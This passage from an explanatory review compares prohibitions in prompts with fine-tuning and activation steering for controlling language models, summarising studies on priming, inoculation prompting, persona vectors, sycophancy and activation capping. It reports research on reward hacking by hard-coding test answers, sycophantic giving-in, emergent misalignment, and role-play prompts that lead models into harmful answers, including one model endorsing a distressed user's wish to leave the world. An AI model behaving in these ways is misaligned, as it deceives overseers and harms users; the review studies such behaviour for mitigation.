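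The choice of models also matters, because GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Bloom-560M, OPT-2.7B and GPT-NeoX-20B had no instruction training, so for them "Do not mention sheep" is only a sentence to continue. But instruction training does not explain the whole pattern. In the paper's regression, GPT-OSS-20B's average rebound was 10.7 bits lower than Bloom's, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's was 4.8 bits lower, the same difference as for Pythia, which had no instruction training.

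### What happens when the baseline is no prohibition

Castricato and colleagues made the direct comparison. They wrote conversations that lead naturally towards a topic, then had each model write the last reply with and without a system prompt that forbade the topic and offered an alternative. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the topic, and its judgements matched those of two human annotators at least 94.5% of the time.

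| Model | Mentions with no prohibition | Mentions with the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The prohibition made OpenHermes-7B more likely to mention the forbidden topic, but only by three percentage points, with a reported uncertainty of 1.3 points. Part of that rise may not be due to priming, because the judge counted any mention, direct or indirect. Even an apology for being unable to discuss American universities could count against the model. The OpenHermes models sometimes answered the forbidden question and then apologised that they were not allowed to talk about it.

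The researchers then trained the OpenHermes models on pairs of replies, one that mentioned a forbidden topic and a revised one that did not. After this training, the prohibition cut mentions from 34% to 17% in the smaller model and from 34% to 15% in the larger one. The test topics did not appear in the training data, so the models had learned to obey this kind of instruction in general. The prompt still named the topic and only the models' response to it had changed, which suggests that priming is a problem mainly for models that follow instructions poorly.

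Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a concept can stay active without a prohibition backfiring. They gave Llama-3.1-8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", covering 17 concepts in 136 contexts. The model named the concept in 10.0% of answers when the prompt didn't mention it, 48.3% when the prompt asked for it, and 0% when the prompt prohibited it. The zero is uncertain because the researchers left rule-breaking answers out of their suppression analyses, and it is unclear from the paper whether they also left them out of this count.

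They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each concept from the model's activations. The concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, somewhat harder when the prompt forbade it, and much harder when the prompt left it out. Answers to prompts that forbade a concept were also slightly closer in meaning to it than answers to prompts that never mentioned it. When the prompt forbade any mention of self-harm, for example, the model often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that this is not a full white bear effect, because forbidding a concept generally activated it less than asking for it did.

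A developer who only wants to keep a word out of the answer may not care about such traces. They matter more if the aim is to keep the model away from a whole subject.

The party game Taboo provides another test, because players have to describe something without using the most obvious words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two models 194 Italian Taboo cards, with and without the list of forbidden words. The share of Gemma-3-4B's descriptions that followed the rules rose from 34.0% without the list to 91.2% with it. For GPT-OSS-20B with step-by-step reasoning turned off, the share rose from 24.7% to 72.2%. With reasoning turned on, it reached 97.4% when the model was given the list.

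Taboo is an easy test for a prohibition in one respect, because it forbids words that a model would often use anyway. A prohibition could make rarer words more likely without this test showing it. But the prompts named every forbidden word, and the models still used those words far less often.

### A second route, through training

A prompt can also have a lasting effect if developers use it during training. In October 2025, two groups published a method called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly ask for behaviour the developers do not want. After training, the model shows less of that behaviour when the prompt does not ask for it.

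Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed this with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned it on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally a model picks up both habits from such data. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it for testing, the model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

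They explain this by how surprising the training answers are to the model. In standard training, the push to raise the score of the correct next token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.02 under the ordinary prompt and 0.95 once the prompt asks for Spanish. The push falls from 0.98 to 0.05, so training puts much less pressure on the model to change its general habits. The capital letters are still surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

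Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for three different datasets. In each case, the model learned the narrow behaviour but showed much less general misalignment. A control prompt that mentioned writing code but not the fault did not have this benefit.

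In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), including Anthropic researchers, applied the idea to reward hacking. They trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer, without solving the general problem. In some training runs, the prompts asked for this kind of program. When they later tested the resulting model with ordinary prompts, it cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained on the same data without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, it also did better than it had before training.

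Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse. So did training with ordinary prompts and adding an instruction to write a general solution only during testing. The researchers found similar benefits in three other settings, where the unwanted behaviours were agreeing with users' wrong answers, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and writing toxic replies.

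Requests that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases, which fits the explanation based on surprise. The fifth case was Qwen-2-7B, which had no instruction training. None of the requests made it cheat beforehand, yet they still protected it, so surprise at the start of training can't be the whole explanation.

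Inoculation works differently from priming within an answer, because the request changes how training updates the weights and the benefit appears after the request is removed. Its success is therefore not evidence that telling a model "do not mention sheep" makes it more likely to mention sheep.

It does point to another way a prohibition could do harm. If a training prompt forbids cheating and the training still rewards a cheat, the cheat is more surprising than it would have been without the prohibition. By the same reasoning, training would push the model harder towards cheating in general, and could teach it to ignore prohibitions. The harm would come from rewarding disobedience, so a developer could avoid it by catching the cheats and withholding the reward.

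Inoculation can also go wrong, and its effect depends on the exact wording. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct protected it against flattery, but "respond as if" worked much less well. Developers must also know which behaviour to inoculate against. Early results from Wichers and colleagues suggest that longer training may weaken the protection. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when prompted to. Tan and colleagues found that a suitable system prompt could bring the unwanted trait back fairly easily.

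## The view that prompting is the strongest simple tool

Prompts often fail, but supporters of prompting say the alternatives usually fail more often. Anyone can write an instruction, test it within minutes and delete it if it doesn't work, without collecting examples or having access to the model's weights. A prompt leaves the model's internal calculations running as its developers intended, so the text normally stays fluent. Supporters also expect prompting to improve as companies keep training models to follow instructions, and they think better wording or more training can fix most failed prohibitions.

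### A direct comparison

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and activation steering as ways to make a model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. The tests used two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature has its own direction in activation space and ideally matches one recognisable concept. Language models had already written short descriptions of the features in Gemma's autoencoders. Wu and colleagues drew 500 of these descriptions for each of four tests, covering two layers in each model.

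They compared several ways of introducing a concept:

- Prompting: another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it in front of the request.
- Fine-tuning: they trained Gemma on 72 answers that contained the concept. One version adjusted all the weights, LoRA trained a small set of added weights, and LoReFT learned small edits to the activations.
- Steering vectors: DiffMean took the average activations for text with the concept and subtracted the average for text without it. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learned a direction through training.
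- Sparse autoencoders: they added the direction of the feature that carried the description.

For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept. They chose the best one on five requests and reported the score on five others. A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades:

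score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any grade is zero, the score is zero, so a method gets no credit for a fluent answer that leaves out the concept or an incoherent answer about it.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested | 0.68 |
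| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Prompting came first, although its average score was less than half the maximum of 2. It matched LoReFT on the smaller model, so its lead over fine-tuning came from the larger one. Prompting scored 50% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while LoReFT scored only 8% higher and LoRA scored lower. This fits the claim that prompting benefits from better models, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

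Steering did badly partly because, with every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the request. Weak steering often leaves the concept out, and either fault sharply lowers the score.

A direction can be good for recognising a concept but poor for producing it, so DiffMean's low steering score doesn't mean it had found the wrong direction. When Wu and colleagues used the same kind of direction to detect whether a text contained a concept, it scored 0.942, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 for a language model asked to judge the text. The sparse autoencoders scored only 0.695 on detection, so some of their features may not have matched their descriptions.

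### Better labels for the autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether poor feature descriptions had made the autoencoders perform worse. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active on posts with the tag and inactive on others. They kept only the best matches and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B.

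On several of the sites, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, far above the original result for autoencoders. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because the topics were simpler, and stayed ahead of the features. On the concept grade alone, the two methods scored nearly the same. Prompting's remaining lead came mostly from relevance and fluency, which fits the researchers' description of feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

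The result is less applicable to developers because Jørgensen and Hansen started with features that matched a topic well, whereas a developer starts with a topic and may find no good feature for it.

Jørgensen and Hansen also say that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions. Developers can still use prompting, since that training comes with the model. The objection matters more to researchers who want to know how much they can control a model through its activations.

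### Bringing a concept in and keeping one out

AxBench provides little evidence about prohibitions, because the task was always to make the model include a concept. When a prompt asks for baseball, the word "baseball" and the instruction both make the model more likely to mention it, but in a prohibition these two effects oppose each other. Prompting could therefore outperform other methods at including a concept and still do worse than them at excluding one.

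Wu and colleagues themselves cite a case that points this way. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text searches, in its code. No method they compared did this better without doing more harm to the model's other abilities.

AxBench also doesn't test two of the weaknesses that critics of prompting stress. The answers were at most 128 tokens long, too short for an instruction to fade over a conversation. The researchers never asked for a concept at a particular strength, so the scores don't show whether a prompt can control that strength.

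### Whether "do this" works better than "don't do that"

When a prohibition fails, supporters of prompting often suggest rewording it as a positive instruction. This advice is hard to test fairly. "Do not use bullet points" rules out one format, while "write three short paragraphs" specifies another. If the second instruction works better, that may be because it contains more information.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing positive and negative instructions with the same meaning. They gave models 100 short tasks, each requiring an answer of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and collected three answers to each version. The results below are for eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

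| Instruction | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

The plain positive instruction beat the plain prohibition by about ten percentage points. But negation can't fully explain the gap, because two of the negative versions did about as well as the positive one. The three most successful versions all contain the phrase "exactly N words". That phrase may have helped more than the negation hurt, but the researchers did not test this.

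A second experiment with nine models supports the idea that other details of the sentence matter. The models complied 54.9% of the time with the original positive instruction and 33.8% of the time with the worst version in the table. They complied only 36.7% of the time with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which has no negation. Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the differences either, at least by human standards. Five people all read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" as requiring exactly N words, yet the models obeyed it 12 percentage points less often than the positive version.

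Another of their tests, in which models had to use a given keyword exactly once, is more relevant to forbidden words. Six models did so in 77.4% of answers after a positive instruction, 55.3% after a "do not" version and 44.3% after an "avoid" version. They failed mostly by leaving the word out. Across seven models, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% with the positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid". The models seem to have treated the negative instruction as a ban on the word. If naming a word next to a negative always made it more likely, they should have repeated it too often.

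The change of wording made little difference to some models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, but made GPT-4o mini do much worse. Which wording worked better also depended on the task. For answers in JSON, a strict data format, the "avoid" version worked best, with 20.6% compliance against 13.1% for the positive version. A developer can't assume the positive wording will be better without testing it.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested how the wording of an instruction changes the unwanted influence of a persona. When a model plays a person with some trait, such as an attitude to risk, the trait can affect answers unrelated to it. The researchers counted an instruction as successful if it removed at least 70% of this influence and kept at least 60% of the intended effect. An instruction that set the scope of the trait and supplied a default succeeded in most cases, while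 a prohibition succeeded in few. However, the better instruction probably also contained more information, and in one forced-choice task it succeeded in only three cases out of five.

In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed more than 99% of the constraints that matched their usual way of writing code. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against it, however the researchers encoded them. The researchers add that "use X" appears easier to follow than "do not use Y", presumably because the model has to avoid writing code it would otherwise write.

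That difference may come more from models' habits than from the wording of the instructions, because people tend to forbid things that models already do. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts found in software, reports that about 31% contained at least one negative instruction. It treats these instructions as evidence of how users deal with tendencies such as wordiness and invented facts. If prohibitions usually oppose a strong habit and positive instructions often don't, prohibitions will fail more often even if the wording makes no difference.

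### What the developers advise

The companies that make the leading models mostly recommend positive instructions, though not because of priming. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, advises developers to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of writing "Do not use markdown in your response" (markdown is the set of symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold text).

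But a longer sample prompt in the same section includes both "DO NOT" and "NEVER". Another example improves the instruction "NEVER use ellipses" by explaining that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. The improved version still names and forbids ellipses. The guide comes closer to the idea of priming when it recommends removing markdown from the prompt, because a prompt's style can influence the answer's style.

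OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired result and avoiding unnecessary absolute rules. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the guide reserves words like "always" and "never" for rules with no exceptions, such as safety rules, and recommends decision rules for matters of judgement. This advice is directed against rigid rules, so it applies to "always" as much as to "never". OpenAI has since published new sample prompts for its GPT-6.2 models.

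Google Cloud warns in its guide to Gemini 3 that the model may apply a broad prohibition too widely. If a prompt says "do not infer", the model may fail to do basic arithmetic with the figures in a document. Google Cloud suggests telling it to calculate and reason from the supplied text without using outside information, which still includes a prohibition, but a much narrower one. It also recommends putting negative constraints at the end of a complex prompt, because the model may drop those that come too early.

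*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) gives the clearest reason for preferring positive wording. "Do not make the answer verbose" doesn't specify the right length, whereas a request for three bullet points of under twenty words each sets a standard that anyone can check. The tutorial reserves prohibitions for hard limits, such as not deleting files without confirmation.

Anthropic and Google give this advice without measurements of how large the benefit is or how often the advice fails, so it counts as professional experience rather than a test. Still, the companies can see how their models behave in many more situations than any published experiment covers.

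Their guides do support the claim that models have become more responsive to instructions. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier models. Forceful wording that was once needed to get a model to use a tool may now make it do so too often, so Anthropic recommends softer language. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for its more advanced models. This suggests that newer models need fewer instructions, but that could be because training has improved their default behavior, not because prompts have become more powerful.

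### Training a model to obey prohibitions

A positive alternative doesn't help much if the model follows instructions poorly. In the Pink Elephant study by Castricato and colleagues, telling the two OpenHermes models to avoid a topic did not help, even though the instruction also gave an alternative topic. The researchers also tried a technique that amplifies the system prompt's influence while the model writes, but it made little difference.

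They turned to training to teach models to avoid whatever topic the prompt named, so that developers would not need a new model for each topic. They called the forbidden topic the "pink elephant" and the permitted alternative the "grey elephant".

They had GPT-4 list about 2,500 pairs of rivals, such as Nike and Adidas. Another model then planned and wrote conversations that began with the permitted topic and drifted to the forbidden one. The same model criticised the last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden topic. After filtering, 162,000 conversations from 29 subject areas remained.

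The researchers trained the models on the original and corrected replies with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Earlier methods had a judge rank several replies, but the researchers could skip that step because they already had the corrected reply as the better one.

After this training, the prohibition cut forbidden mentions by at least half in both models. Without the prohibition, the models mentioned the topics about as often as before, so they had not simply learned to avoid them. Scores on general tests of ability changed little.

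In the early 2024 study, even the best models mentioned the forbidden topic in about one reply in seven. Some of the test conversations asked about it directly, which made a mention hard to avoid. The study left open whether models could also avoid broad categories or several forbidden topics at once.

### Em dashes

A more recent case concerns the em dash, the long dash that many readers now associate with AI writing. ChatGPT used to keep writing em dashes after users told it not to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On 14 November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would obey if users put the request in their custom instructions, a setting for lasting preferences. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that the company confirmed the change. Digital Trends adds that the request might not work in an ordinary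 message. Altman's post gave no figures and did not explain how OpenAI had made the change.

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured how well models obey such a request, though not through ChatGPT's custom instructions. Four models each wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics. The prompt gave only the topic in the first condition, also ruled out markdown in the second, and added "Do not use em dashes" in the third.

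| Model | Topic only | No markdown | No markdown and no em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words. Naming the em dash in the prohibition did not make any of the four models use it more. Even GPT-4.1, which followed the instruction least closely, used about two thirds fewer than it did with no instruction. Its remaining rate of 3.9 was still above the average of 3.2 that Freeburg found in published essays by people, so a user who counted only the remaining dashes might have thought the instruction had failed. When Freeburg asked GPT-4.1 for longer essays, of 5,000 words on each of three topics, the prohibition only halved its rate, from 14.0 to 7.0.

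Claude Opus 4.6 is the best example of a prompt overcoming a strong tendency. It often used em dashes by default, almost never when told to avoid markdown, and never when told to avoid em dashes. GPT-5.4 also reached zero, but it used few em dashes by default. Much of the improvement since GPT-4.1 therefore came from a change in the model's default behavior rather than from prompting.

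## The view that behaviour should be changed from inside the model

GPT-4.1 kept using em dashes after Freeburg told it not to, and there was no obvious way to make the instruction stronger. Some researchers would rather change the computation that produces the dashes. A developer can do this by training the model further, as OpenAI did to remove the goblins, or by editing the model's activations as it writes.

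Editing the activations has some apparent advantages over an instruction. It changes the numbers from which the model computes its answer, so its effect doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence. The prompt doesn't have to name the unwanted thing, which avoids the risk of priming. A developer can also adjust the strength of the edit in small numerical steps.

### Adding a direction and removing it

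Researchers usually make a steering vector by subtracting one average from another, as the DiffMean method did in AxBench. For a flattery vector, they might record the activations at one layer for flattering and plain answers to the same questions:

v = average for flattering answers − average for plain answers

Subtracting the plain average from the flattering average largely cancels out whatever the two sets share, such as the subjects of the questions, and leaves a direction, v, from plain to flattering. Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. If the flattering average is (4, 5) and the plain average is (1, 1), then v = (3, 4).

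To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer as the model writes:

h′ = h + a·v

A positive strength a pushes the model towards flattery, and a negative one pushes it away. If h = (2, 1) and a = −0.5, the new activations are (2, 1) − (1.5, 2) = (0.5, −1). The later layers then compute from these numbers.

Ablation removes however much of the direction is present. It uses a version of the vector with a length of 1, written here as u. The length of (3, 4) is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The formula is

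h′ = h − (h·u)u

The term h·u measures how far the activations extend along the flattery direction. Here it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2u, or (1.2, 1.6), from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in that direction.

Steering moves all activations by the same distance, however large their flattery component. In the example, steering took that component from 2 to −0.5, while ablation took it to 0. Neither value is obviously the right target, because the component averages 1.4 in plain answers, where the model isn't flattering anyone, and both edits push it below that.

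### Vectors from a description of a trait

In 2025, Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, automated this method for character traits and called the results persona vectors. Lambert describes the procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A researcher supplies the name of a trait and a short description. A language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The target model answers under both, and the vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases. The method still needs text that names the trait, but only to make the vector.

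In Lambert's example of how the effect grows with strength, a vector for "evil" makes the model's advice slightly less ethical at 0.5, leads it to suggest manipulation and deception at 1.5, and produces extreme harmful content at 2.5. Feng and colleagues later found that personality scores rose almost in a straight line with strength for nine out of ten vectors. This is good evidence that adjusting the strength can give gradual control, at least for broad personality traits.

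Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steered three small models against sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and hallucination (making things up). Trait scores started between 4% and 34%, and all were below 6% after steering. Coherence stayed above 89% except when the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B against hallucination at the highest strength. Its coherence then fell to 40%, so its low hallucination score in that case is not much of a success.

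Tang and colleagues mainly studied a variant called preventative steering. The developer adds the trait's vector while fine-tuning the model on data that would teach the trait, then removes the vector. As with inoculation prompting, training then builds less of the trait into the weights, because the vector already supplies it.

Chen and Arditi had recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. In tests by Tang and colleagues, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the vector's strength changed. But the vector only partly prevented the traits. Trait scores were between 89% and 100% after fine-tuning without it, and still between 28% and 95% with it at full strength.

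The vectors also changed how the models responded to harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector cut the success rate of such requests on one safety test from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score only fell to 77.3%. The vector may have undone damage caused by the fine-tuning data. In Llama, the sycophancy vector raised the success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. A developer who checked only the trait score and MMLU would have missed both changes. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller change could be noise.

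### Steering against a "stay truthful" prompt

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked two small models factual questions, then told them that the answer didn't seem right. The models often gave up correct answers. The researchers compared two ways to prevent this: a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful, and steering selected attention heads away from a direction associated with giving in. They took this direction from a classifier trained to recognise sycophantic replies.

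| | Gemma-3-4B, first answer | Gemma-3-4B, after the challenge | Llama-3.2-3B, first answer | Llama-3.2-3B, after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.4% | 42.6% | 51.8% | 37.2% |
| "Stay truthful" prompt | 62.8% | 48.1% | 58.5% | 48.2% |
| Steered attention heads | 54.8% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 49.3% |

The figures are the shares of correct answers. Steering did best after the challenge, but on Llama it beat the prompt by only about one percentage point. The prompt also made the first answers more accurate, while steering hardly changed their accuracy.

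Steering did less to help Gemma keep its correct answers than its gain suggests. The share it gave up when challenged fell only from 40.7% to 34.4%, so most of the gain must have come from wrong answers that it corrected. In Llama the share fell from 51.7% to 25.0%, which is a real gain in resistance. Since the prompt asked for truthfulness and did not forbid anything, the experiment can't show whether steering works better than a prohibition.

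The effects of steering depended heavily on where in the model the researchers applied it. Their classifier recognised sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy from the activations that pass between layers in the middle of Gemma, but steering those activations had erratic effects. Steering four of Llama's feed-forward networks at once cut the accuracy of its first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%. Steering several of these networks also sometimes reduced the output to fragments such as "Einstein, but Einstein...". As in AxBench, a direction that was good for recognising something could be poor for controlling it.

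### Anti-bias prompts and internal edits in hiring

The strongest evidence for internal edits comes from a test of hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models 111 real résumés from IT workers and asked whether each applicant should get an interview. They changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the groups.

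Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a long statement of principles. When the prompt contained little else, the instructions seemed to work, and the open models showed a racial gap of about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

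With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning in the biased cases and found no mention of race or gender.

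Because every prompt had an anti-bias instruction, these results don't show what the gap would have been without one. The instructions may have reduced it, left it unchanged or caused part of it. But an instruction can look effective in a short test prompt and fail in a more realistic one.

For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using a separate set of artificial examples. Plain ablation worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers. The researchers therefore moved the activations to a neutral midpoint instead of to zero:

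h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

Here b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along the direction. In the flattery example, the averages are 6.4 and 1.4, so the edit moves every activation to 3.9. That value is more typical for the model than zero, which may be why this edit did less damage. The researchers applied it at every layer and to every token.

In the four open models, the edit typically reduced the gap to less than one point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked on anonymous résumés that mentioned a link to a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The researchers had not used colleges to find the directions, so the edit seems to have affected something general in how the models represent race. But the prompts still included the anti-bias instructions, so the comparison is between a prompt alone and a prompt with an edit.

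The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma-2, by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. It also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate from 53.5% to 67.0% with the realistic prompts.

Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't explain a rise this large. Closing a 12-point gap by raising one group to the other's rate would lift the average by only 6 points. The edit must also have made this model more lenient in general, which an employer who checked only for bias would not have noticed.

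### Keeping a model in character

An internal edit can also act only when needed. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average when the model answered as itself, which gave a direction that points towards the model's usual assistant character.

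Steering constantly along this axis would also change answers that need no correction. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum, τ, for the model's position on it, a method they call activation capping:

h′ = h − u·min(h·u − τ, 0)

If the position h·u is at or above the minimum τ, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the edit adds enough of u to raise it to τ. For example, if the position is 2 and τ is 3, the edit adds 1u. The researchers set τ near the average position for ordinary assistant answers. They applied the edit to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

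They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character who would probably go along with a harmful request. Without capping, models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of these prompts, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. At that rate, a model that gave harmful answers to 80% of the prompts would still give them to about 32%. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using these same tests, so capping might do slightly worse on new ones.

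Capping also helped in conversations where nobody was trying to trick the model. In one, Llama gradually presented itself as the special companion of a simulated user in distress, then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. They compared capping with no intervention, so it is unclear whether regular reminders in the prompt would have worked as well.

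A minimum that suits one language may not suit another. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. They compared the axes with the English one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

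In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary answers fell below the minimum set for English. Capping would therefore alter answers that needed no correction, and would alter them most in languages with little text on the web. The English axis transferred better than the minimum did. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from its assistant character in nine languages, using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points.

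### Too much force

A strength setting is useful only if raising it reliably increases the intended effect. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impressions of famous people. As they raised the strength, the behaviour first became more pronounced and then faded. The answers' coherence and relevance scores fell steadily, approaching zero at the highest strengths.

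The results also depended on the type of behaviour. The table gives average scores out of 100 for how clearly the answers showed it.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's general manner but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Results for format were unpredictable, as steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters. They also found no way to predict success from the vectors. The size of the difference between the contrasting examples had almost no correlation with how well steering worked.

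Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. It is unclear which steering strengths were included in that average, and a developer who tuned the strength for each behaviour would probably do better. The study also used one small model and steered at a single layer. Like AxBench, it tested adding behaviours, so it provides little evidence about removing them.

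Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B and used it to steer the model towards and away from altruism. The model had to divide $100 with another player who had no say in the split. It gave away an average of $15 without steering and up to $55 at a strength of 3. Steering away from altruism had a much weaker effect. The model's offers fell slightly down to a strength of −2, but rose again at more negative strengths.

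An edit against a trait can therefore increase the behaviour it was meant to reduce, as some fear prohibitions do. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism in activation space. The low starting point may also matter, since an average gift of $15 can't fall very far. When the edit was very strong in either direction, the model's stated reasons stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

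They also found that a model can sound different without acting differently. In a game about trusting a partner who had previously broken the player's trust, the model grading the answers rated them as more forgiving when steering towards forgiveness was stronger. But the steered model handed over less money, and wrote about rebuilding confidence with small, cautious amounts. Most studies of steering rely on another model's judgement of the text, so they may overstate how much behaviour has changed.

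### Traits that do not move

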